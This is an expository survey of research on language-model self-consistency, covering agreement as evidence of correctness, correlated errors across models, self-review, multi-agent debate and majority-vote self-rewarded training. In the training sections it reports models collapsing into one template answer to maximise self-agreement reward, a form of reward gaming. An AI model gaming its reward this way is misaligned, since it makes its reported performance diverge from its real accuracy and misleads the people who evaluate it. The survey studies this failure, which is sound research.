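On harder questions, agreement can be a much weaker sign that an answer is correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples collected by 53 members of a graduate course, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, barely better than its overall error rate of 52%. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its reasoning, its error rate was 28% in high-agreement cases, compared with 42% overall.

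Some of this agreement was on an answer's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content across orders only 35% of the time. Repeating each question with the options in a fixed order would have hidden this.

Agreement was still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once the samples reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples without raising the error rate.

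### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They are hard to compare with models that don't, because the two groups also differ in size and training. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their weights.

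The study sampled eight answers to each problem and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. If a problem has n wrong samples, and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the collision index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose six samples are wrong, of which four are "12" and two are "15". Then C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. C would be 1 if all six matched and 0 if all six differed.

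The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Test | 8B, on | 8B, off | 32B, on | 32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

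If reasoning made no difference, the probability of ten results in the same direction would be about 1 in 1,000. This figure slightly overstates the evidence because the ten comparisons share two models and five tests. A more serious concern is that models make fewer errors when they reason, so the averages with and without reasoning cover different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that each model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Reasoning still raised the index in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by almost as much as before.

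Voting should be less effective when more of the wrong answers match. Suppose three of eight samples are right. The right answer wins if the five wrong answers all differ, but loses five to three if they are all the same.

However, similarity among wrong answers can affect the vote only when fewer than half of the samples are right. If most are right, the vote is right anyway. Wrong answers were more alike with reasoning, but reasoning also cut the share of problems with fewer than half of the samples right from 37% to 14% on average.

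The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The direct evidence that matching errors make the right answer lose the vote is also weak. When fewer than half of the samples were right, voting chose the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models, a difference that could be due to chance.

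Weighting the votes by confidence didn't recover the loss. Althoubi tried seven methods on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote. In the smaller Qwen3 model, the weight fitted to the probability of the final answer changed sign. A higher probability suggested a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. This may be because the chain of reasoning has already committed the model to an answer, so the probability mostly reflects how firm that commitment is.

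### Are more consistent models safer?

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a reason to be cautious about choosing the most consistent model when a company wants a model to check its own work. They define consistency as agreement between a model's output and its later judgement of that output. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question.

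They ran 12 such tests on ten models and compared the results with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical exam. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, an increase of 0.1 went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

This link appeared only when comparing different models. Within a single model, greater consistency about a medical concept didn't predict more mistakes about it. The evidence is therefore a comparison of ten models that differ in many other ways, so it can't show that consistency causes mistakes.

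Some models may also tend to say yes, which would lead them to approve their own output more often and so look more consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from real consistency. The link also weakened considerably when they removed one test, in which the model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Many of the physicians' examples involved a similar fault, such as advice that pointed in the right direction but left out a safety warning.

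### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If a model's samples share its errors, asking a different model can help, but this works best when the models' errors are independent, and so far they are not. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,264 of the same items. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 45. They were both wrong on 282, and on 159 of those both were also consistent. Some overlap is expected because some questions are harder for any model, but it still makes agreement between the two weaker evidence than their separate error rates suggest.

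Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors with each other, and so did accurate models, regardless of who made them.

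Shared errors distort evaluation when one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, using 38 models and ten tests. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide anyway. They then measured the pair's excess agreement on a scale where 0 means the pair agreed as often as this estimate predicts and 1 is the maximum.

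The excess averaged 0.17 for the pairs of models with the most similar writing and 0.09 for the pairs with the least similar. The measure of similarity was how much one model's text helped a program compress the other's, after removing the effect of character frequency. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. These figures are modest, but the adjustment counts misconceptions shared by all models as part of the baseline, and those also mislead anyone who relies on agreement between models.

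Correlated errors also limit how much combining many models helps. If N estimates have errors with correlation r, averaging them is as good as averaging N / [1 + (N − 1)r] independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty such estimates are therefore worth only 1.65 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 1.7. Thirty samples from one model are worth even less, about 1.1, because their errors correlate at 0.91. Mistakes in the answer key could also look like shared errors, but removing the suspicious questions changed the shared error by only about 5%.

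Models also make correlated errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event pushes everyone's error in the same direction. The human forecasters also answered different questions, so the two results are not directly comparable.

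A vote among models can do worse than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, which can only be identified with an answer key, was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often missed it because models that were wrong chose the same option 87% of the time.

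Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied the questions that every model gets wrong. No vote can be right on these, and neither can any other method that picks one of the models' answers. Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how common such questions are. Suppose three models each get half of the questions wrong, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as if their errors were independent. Two very different situations fit this description:

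- All three are wrong on a quarter of the questions. On each remaining quarter, a different model is the only one that is wrong.
- All three are right on a quarter of the questions. On each remaining quarter, a different model is the only one that is right.

In the first situation, all three fail together 25% of the time, and in the second they never do.

Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The ratio of the observed rate to the predicted one is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems, but the result shows that adding models to a vote can leave more shared errors than their pairwise correlations suggest.

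Different models can still help find errors. Tan and colleagues checked how often another model made the same self-consistent error as Qwen2.5-7B, and found overlaps of 5% to 29%. These overlaps are high for open-ended questions, where unrelated errors would rarely match, but most of the errors were not shared.

They used this in a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe turns its activations into an error score. The final score is

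(1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × verifier's score,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of the verifier. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, large verifiers helped more than small ones.

Both probes must be trained on answers marked right or wrong, but those answers can come from another subject. When the probes were trained on answers to science questions and tested on answers to trivia questions, the verifier raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.80.

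## Does a model that re-examines its answers correct them?

A model can also, when prompted, review the answer it has just given, without any training or new facts. Each review applies the answering rule T once more and may correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong.

### Where repeated reviews lead

Let a be the chance that a review turns a right answer wrong, and b the chance that it turns a wrong answer right. If a share p of the answers is right, the share after one review is

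p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the chance that a review makes a correct answer wrong, and b the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Accuracy stops changing when the losses, pa, equal the gains, (1 − p)b, which happens at p = b/(a + b). With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, accuracy settles at 67%. A model that starts at 50% improves, but one that starts at 80% drops to 78% after one review and about 73% after five.

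Each review multiplies the distance from the 67% level by 1 − a − b, here 0.85, so accuracy approaches that level from any starting point. At that level, each further review still makes about 33 of every 1,000 answers wrong and corrects about 33 others.

When both rates are close to zero, the answers rarely change. With a = 0.0005 and b = 0.001, accuracy still approaches 67%, but a model that starts at 80% is at 78% after 100 reviews. If both rates are exactly zero, every set of answers is a fixed point, as when Hugh repeats the machine's reply.

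Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this model of revision on eight language models and eight sets of tasks. The two rates, estimated from a single review, closely predicted accuracy over five reviews. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. They call this final accuracy an upper bound, which is true only for a model that starts below it.

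The formula treats all wrong answers as equally easy to correct. Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy, its reviews never make a right answer wrong, and the first review corrects a tenth of the errors. The formula predicts that accuracy will approach 100% with repeated reviews. But if half of the original errors are self-consistent and no review changes them, accuracy can't exceed 90%.

### Measured rates

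Some early reports of successful self-review relied on an answer key. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how much the key contributed. When GPT-3.5 stopped revising once its answer matched the key, which forces a to zero, its accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, one review lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4, also without the key, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on grade-school mathematics after two reviews.

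Other reported gains came from a poor first prompt. On one constrained writing task, review raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and review lowered the score to 75.1%.

Models of that generation rarely repaired their own solutions, even when the solution was known to be wrong. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023), GPT-4 repaired 8.0% of its own wrong solutions to mathematics problems, compared with 37.5% of those by the weaker LLaMA-2-70B. The problems that GPT-4 gets wrong are probably harder than those LLaMA-2-70B gets wrong, so the gap may not mean that GPT-4 is worse at correcting its own work.

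Newer models vary widely. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured one round of review in 29 models with downloadable weights. The table gives some of the results. Its last column applies the formula b/(a + b), assuming later reviews would have the same rates.

| Model and task | a | b | Before | After | Would settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no reading questions | 5.4% | 35.0% | 89.3% | 88.2% | 87% |
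| Olmo 3.1 32B, same questions | 1.4% | 20.7% | 85.8% | 87.6% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 19.1% | 35.0% | 17.4% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 4.2% | 48.1% | 79.5% | 86.1% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, cause and effect | 3.3% | 40.1% | 66.6% | 77.8% | 92% |

When Llama 3.1 70B reviewed its answers, it corrected over a third of the wrong ones and spoiled only one in 18 of the right ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it had started with eight times as many right answers as wrong ones. A strong model must therefore spoil right answers at a very low rate (*a*) for review to be worthwhile.

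The largest gain in the table, from a first score of 17.4%, probably overstates how much review helps. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) reports about 74% for Llama 3.1 8B on problems from the same collection without any review. The gap suggests that a problem with the first attempt, such as its format or a length limit, lowered the first score, and that review partly made up for it. The two DeepSeek models are better evidence that review can help, because they started from reasonable scores and changed few right answers to wrong ones.

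Across 82 combinations of model and task, review lowered accuracy in 39. It did the most damage on the reading questions, where it lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models. Zhang also tried five wordings of the request on 11 models with these questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, and pressing the model to switch changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

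### Drift and freezing

The form of the answer affects both rates. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions about ambiguous pronouns and common misconceptions, with and without answer options, and let them revise their answers up to five times.

Free-form answers improved in the first round or two of revision. After that, accuracy levelled off or fell, as revisions increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers hardly changed, whether the model's first choice was right or wrong.

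Two constant rates would move accuracy in only one direction, so they don't fit a rise followed by a fall. The rates may change as the conversation grows, since each model saw all its earlier attempts. Differences between questions could also produce the pattern, if reviews quickly correct the easy errors and then slowly replace right answers to other questions with wrong ones.

Models trained to reason at length often review their work before they answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' own reasoning to test whether they would recover. Every model sometimes did, but success rates fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points across all models except DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, whose rate fell only a little.

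Even so, more attempts within one chain of reasoning can make the answer worse. *FoE* (2026) reports that the first solution a reasoning model writes tends to be its best. It describes errors as trees, in which a wrong value or assumption causes more errors in later steps that reuse it. Correcting a later error doesn't help much while the original error remains in the text, because the model keeps building on it.

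### Debate among copies

Copies of a model can also read each other's answers and then answer again, which researchers call multi-agent debate. Choi and colleagues compared debate among five copies with a plain majority vote on the copies' first answers. These are the averages over seven tests:

| Model | One answer | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate | Vote, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
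| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

Debate usually beat a single answer, but voting did at least as well with less computation. Qwen scored higher with voting than with two rounds of debate only because of an arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, the two methods tied at about 73%. Huang and colleagues had found a similar gap with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, where voting scored 88.2% and debate 83.0%, each using nine responses.

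Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model that resembles drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an urn holds two right balls and three wrong ones, so a copy gives the right answer 40% of the time. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same kind, just as a copy becomes more likely to give an answer after seeing it. The share of right balls rises to 3/6 with probability 0.4 and falls to 2/6 with probability 0.6. The average share is 0.4 × 3/6 + 0.6 × 2/6, which is still 40%.

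A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. As balls accumulate in the urn, each new one changes the proportions less, so the proportions settle down. A debate of this kind therefore becomes stable without becoming more accurate on average.

The proof assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. If drawing a right ball added two right balls and drawing a wrong ball added only one wrong ball, the expected share of right balls after one draw would be about 43%. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets Choi and colleagues' theorem beside another proof, in which debate can beat voting. In that second proof, accuracy is expected to rise if one of the answers being debated strongly reflects the true one. The two proofs differ in whether they assume a model can recognise a right answer that it didn't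 find itself.

Debate therefore needs a right answer to recognise and a bias towards right answers. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that the gains from debate tracked how often the opening proposals included a right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recommends more varied opening answers to make this more likely. It also shows that giving more weight to confident answers creates the bias, provided confidence goes with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training models to criticise the answers they read can also create it.

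### When most of the group starts out wrong

In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) asked whether a system could keep good revisions and block bad ones. In the basic experiment, a model answered a multiple-choice question, learned that several peers had chosen a different option, and answered again. It saw how many peers disagreed but none of their arguments.

A revision does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter for harmful revisions has to detect whether the original answer was right. Hu tested signals of correctness, including the model's stated confidence and its activations. Across six model families, the best signal scored an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. A filter strict enough to block 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the good ones. The reasons one model wrote for its revisions were no better than chance as a signal, with an AUROC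 of 0.46.

Hu also adjusted the activations directly to raise or lower a model's confidence in its answers. Within the practical range, this changed how often the model revised them, but good and bad revisions increased or decreased together.

An imperfect filter can still be useful. Zhang trained one to predict from the first answer whether a review was worthwhile. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% without review, 72.3% with it and 86.0% with the filter. But on the cause-and-effect questions, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it reviewed every answer, and using its filter eliminated the entire gain. Zhang describes the filter results as exploratory, and training such a filter requires answers already marked right or wrong.

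When models revise in a group, their errors reinforce each other. Hu had groups of models revise their answers repeatedly after seeing one another's choices. On questions about misconceptions, groups reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time if they began mostly right, but only 0% to 32% of the time if they began mostly wrong.

The system that resampled its own answer three times and took the majority also had stable points at both ends and a tipping point between them. Hu calculated from the behaviour of single models that the tipping point should lie where 36% to 39% of the group starts with the right answer, and the experimental results roughly matched this.

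Enlarging the group from 6 to 24 members made no difference. Groups of different models scored 60% to 66%, while their best member scored 71% to 77%. When a minority had the right answer, the majority outvoted it at least 71% of the time, although this figure comes from at most 21 questions per run.

Changing what a model saw before it revised did help. A unanimous panel of wrong peers caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed panel. Hu concludes that systems should add information before a revision, for instance from an outside check, rather than filter revisions afterwards. The experiments support only part of this advice, because they varied the panel but did not test outside checks. The groups were also small and mostly built from related models. Since the basic experiment left out arguments, we can learn little from it about whether a good argument could rescue a correct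 minority.

### Models that call themselves

The recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues handle a long document by calling a model on pieces of it. The main model initially receives little more than the document's length, and it saves the called models' replies in variables. The called models answer directly at depth 1 but can make further calls at greater depths.

Extra depth helped one model and often hurt another:

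| Depth | GPT-5, finding matching pairs | Qwen3-Coder, counting categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no calls) | 43.9 | 43.5 |
| 1 | 58.0 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 32.0 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's decline to faulty code. The model often made syntax errors, and at greater depths the called models made them too. On a research task, however, its score rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.0 at depth 2.

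*Think, But Don't Overthink* found losses with two other models. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on the counting task when it read the text directly, 60.0% with one level of calls and 55.0% with two. Each figure comes from one run on 20 questions, so the difference between one level and two could easily be chance. The drop from 86.6% is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that splitting up a task lowers accuracy when a model can already do the task whole.

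In this design, a called copy returns only its final answer to the caller, as in the trained models of *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026). A false start that the copy abandons therefore never enters the caller's text, where it could cause more errors, but a wrong final answer still does.

Self-review also causes problems here. In one run, Qwen3-Coder was given the task of listing pairs of users, and after the first step it had an answer stored in a variable. It then checked the list, started again and regenerated the answer five times. When it finally had to return a result, it wrote a new answer instead of using the stored list, and the new answer was wrong.

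More disciplined checking may work better. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% with recursive calls and 65.6% when Zhang and colleagues added instructions on how to divide the work. The instructions also tell the model to verify each subanswer before using it, for example by asking again in different words and accepting the answer only if both replies agree. Nobody has measured this check's effect separately from that of the better division of work. A self-consistent error would pass the check because both replies would contain it.

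The instructions also cover questions that depend on each other in a loop. The model should guess one answer, work out the others from it, and test whether the results satisfy the condition that closes the loop. If they don't, it tries another guess. Once a guess passes, the model freezes all the answers, so if several sets would pass, it keeps the first one it finds.

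## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Voting and debate leave the model itself unchanged. In 2025, two research groups turned the vote into a training signal. Zuo and colleagues called their method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, called theirs self-rewarded training. Both use the same loop:

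1. Take a batch of questions and sample several answers to each.
2. Find the most frequent answer to each question. This is its majority-vote label.
3. Give each sample a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the model slightly so that responses like the rewarded ones become more likely.
5. Return to step 1 with the adjusted model.

Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step and 32 samples per question. The loop needs no answer key, so it can train a model on the test questions that will be used to evaluate it. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) is named for this use.

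Many training methods compare each sample's reward with the average reward for its question. If all 32 samples agree, they all earn 1, the average is 1, and the comparison gives the model no reason to change. So once the model is unanimous on every question, its answers are a fixed point of the loop, whether they are true or false. (Some versions add a small penalty for drifting away from the original model, which still pulls on the answers slightly.)

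Disagreement becomes harder to sustain as the majority grows. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows this for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method. GRPO takes the difference between each sample's reward and the average reward for that question, then divides it by the spread of those rewards. If 31 of 32 samples agree, each of them gets a training signal of only +0.18, while the one dissenting sample gets −5.6, even if it is the only correct one.

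### How the first majority takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the loop does to a single question. Training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the current model, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the labels stay fixed and the model trains until it has nothing more to gain. This full update multiplies the probability of each rewarded response by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If p is the probability of the majority answer, its odds are p/(1 − p), and

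new odds = old odds × e^(1/β).

For example, suppose β is 1, so each full update multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. The model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various other answers 25% of the time. The wrong answer's odds start at 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. The first update raises them to 1.81, which is a probability of 64%. The other answers keep their proportions and share what is left:

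| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

If the right answer had started at 40% and the wrong one at 35%, the right answer would have reached 93% instead. He and colleagues call this process sharpening because it exaggerates whatever preference the model already had.

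Their theorem makes two assumptions:

- The majority answer stays the same from the first round onwards.
- Every step raises the probability of that answer.

By the theorem, the probability of the first majority answer then converges to 100%. Near convergence, each full update multiplies the probability of all other answers by about e^(−1/β).

The first assumption is doubtful when the top two answers have similar probabilities. With 32 samples, there is more than a one-in-three chance that an answer with a probability of 35% gets more votes than one with a probability of 40%, so luck in the early votes could decide which answer takes over. With 1,000 samples, the chance is only about 3%.

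The convergence rate applies to full updates, while real training takes one small step and then votes again. Shafayat and colleagues set the penalty's strength to 0.001, at which a full update would multiply the odds by e^1000 and settle the model's answer at once. The small steps make training gradual, but they also make the second assumption less secure, because a probability that rises by less and less each time could level off below 100%.

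He and colleagues checked the idea by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on one question at a time, for 25 questions. They rewarded confident responses instead of using a majority vote. In 22 cases the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred. Two of the other three answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. For the two that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually right even though the model's default answer was wrong, so training still strengthened something the model already had.

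*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a majority-vote label can be wrong. The most common answer among the samples may differ from the model's most likely answer, or the model's most likely answer may itself be wrong. Taking more samples reduces only the first kind of error. Wang and colleagues add that there is generally no way to identify a wrong majority without outside supervision.

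### Rise and collapse

The loop often works well at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on three collections of problems and tested it on other problems. Peak accuracy was about double the original model's for all three collections, and for two of them the loop did as well as training on the correct answers.

The third collection, DAPO, contains about 17,400 problems. The self-rewarded model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while a model trained on the correct answers kept improving slowly. After the fall, the self-rewarded model responded to almost every question with nearly random text followed by the same template answer. Its reward jumped when its accuracy fell, because a model that gives one answer to everything always agrees with itself and so earns the highest possible reward.

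In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote labels. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, every sample ended with the answer 0. In two examples, the model still solved the problem correctly before giving 0 as its final answer. It calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose should be added to 100 grams of water to get a certain concentration, and it found the maximum speed of a wheel.

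Other rewards based on the model's own output fail too, in different ways. He and colleagues compared five of them on DAPO:

- **Majority voting** and **self-certainty**, which rewards the model for being far from undecided about each next word, declined most slowly.
- **Probability**, which multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a response, led to very short responses, because every extra word lowers the product.
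- **Two entropy rewards**, which favour low uncertainty averaged over the whole response, led to repetitive text, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has started to repeat.

They also varied the number of samples, the batch size and other settings. Nearly every choice eventually failed, and their most stable combination still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

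How long a model lasts under majority voting depends heavily on its earlier training. In Rahman and colleagues' main experiments, majority voting helped only a model specialised in mathematics. A Llama model failed at first but improved when they trained it on mathematical text and worked solutions beforehand. He et al. found that models that lasted longer under majority voting also tended to gain more from training on correct answers.

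Wang and colleagues tried TTRL on 30 combinations of model and test, with mixed results. It raised accuracy in 23, lowered it in four, and collapsed in three. They measured accuracy after a fixed amount of training rather than at its peak.

Even without a collapse, agreement can improve faster than accuracy. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, using either majority-vote labels or the correct answers. The share of samples giving the most common answer rose much faster with majority-vote labels. With those labels, accuracy levelled off at around step 125, soon after agreement reached its ceiling, and ended at 22%, up from 7.5%. Training on the correct answers gave 63%, which is an upper limit because the model was tested on the same problems.

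### When wrong labels cancel out

Sharpening can't explain all of the early gains. If training only moved the model's answers towards its original majority answer on each question, the trained model could never be more accurate than the original majority vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that TTRL exceeded this limit. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was right 66.4% of the time before training and 85.2% after. Even the trained model's single answers were right more often than the original vote.

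Training on some questions must therefore have improved the answers to others. Some of this improvement may have come simply from learning the expected answer format, since He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes early gains to it.

Questions affect each other because they share the model's weights. Each training step changes the weights once, using the summed updates from a whole batch of questions. Wilson and colleagues found that at batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own contribution caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong label therefore barely affects the model's output on its own question, but many wrong labels could do harm if they push the weights in the same direction.

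Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority-vote labels with the update that correct labels would have produced from the same samples:

vote update = (1 − s) × correct update + M

Here s is the shrinkage, the part of the correct update that is missing from the vote update. M is the misdirection, the part of the vote update at right angles to the correct one. Shrinkage mostly acts like a lower learning rate, while misdirection moves the model in a direction that the correct update would not.

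Suppose every question contributes a useful push of 1 in a shared direction, and a quarter of the questions have wrong labels that each add an error of size 4. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they add up like the steps of a random walk, so n errors have a combined length of about 4√n. In a batch of 100 questions, the 25 errors add up to about 20, compared with a useful push of 100. In a batch of 10,000, the 2,500 errors add up to about 200, compared with 10,000. The combined error falls from 20% of the useful push to 2%, although a quarter of the labels are still wrong.

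If the errors all point the same way, 25 of them add up to 100, which is as large as the useful push. In the larger batch, both are 100 times as big, so the total error is still 100% of the useful push.

Wilson and colleagues tested which case applies to real models by measuring the cosine of the angle between pairs of updates. The cosine is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Even two updates from correct labels had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84 when they came from different questions, because much of each update is specific to its questions. The cosine between an update from majority-vote labels and one from correct labels was almost as high. After correcting for the random choice of questions, they found that this cosine was about 1 on all five models tested.

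The first training batch for one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Base, contained 76 questions with a wrong majority answer. The update from the whole batch still made correct responses more likely on 82% of these questions, because the effect of the rest of the batch outweighed that of each question's own wrong label.

### Random errors and shared errors

To check that the direction of the errors was responsible, Wilson and colleagues damaged correct labels on purpose. In one version, they picked responses at random and switched their marks between right and wrong. In the other, they switched about the same number of marks by a rule, counting the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table shows the corrected cosine with the update from undamaged labels:

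| Share of marks switched | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Estimates can exceed 1 because of sampling error.)

Random switching makes the update smaller without changing its direction. If 30% of the marks are switched, 70% of the pushes go the right way and 30% the opposite way, which on average leaves 40% of the original push. The length rule favours short responses on every question, so its errors add up. By the time 30% of its marks are wrong, the update points slightly away from the correct one.

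Majority-vote labels behaved like random errors. On the same responses, 7.5% of their marks were wrong and their cosine was 0.997. The result should therefore fail where many questions share the same error. Wilson and colleagues give widely held misconceptions as an example.

In a related test over whole training runs, Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, as a wrong majority vote would. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models, and a Qwen model on puzzles about grids and graphs, did worse once half the labels were wrong. Tolerance of wrong labels therefore seems to depend on the model and the subject.

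### Why a good step doesn't guarantee a good run

Wilson and colleagues describe their result as local because it compares single updates from the same model, and small differences can build up over a run. By step 20, training on correct labels had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's majority-vote accuracy on 500 unseen problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on majority-vote labels had raised it only to 77.2%. The gap was much smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose by 26 percentage points with correct labels and 24 with majority-vote labels. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap in majority-vote accuracy at step 10, which suggests that misdirection within each batch wasn't the cause.

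One possible cause is that errors at different steps are slightly related. The total of unrelated errors should grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, an exponent of 0.5. For errors of these sizes over only the nine steps measured, the exponent would be 0.54. The measured exponent was 0.59, so the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The correct updates still grew faster than the errors, with an exponent of 0.76.

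Sharpening also appeared in the run with majority-vote labels, where the gap between the model's reward and its true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points. In the run with correct labels, the gap stayed at 9 or 10 points. Without the correct answers, the growing gap would have looked like an improvement in the model's performance.

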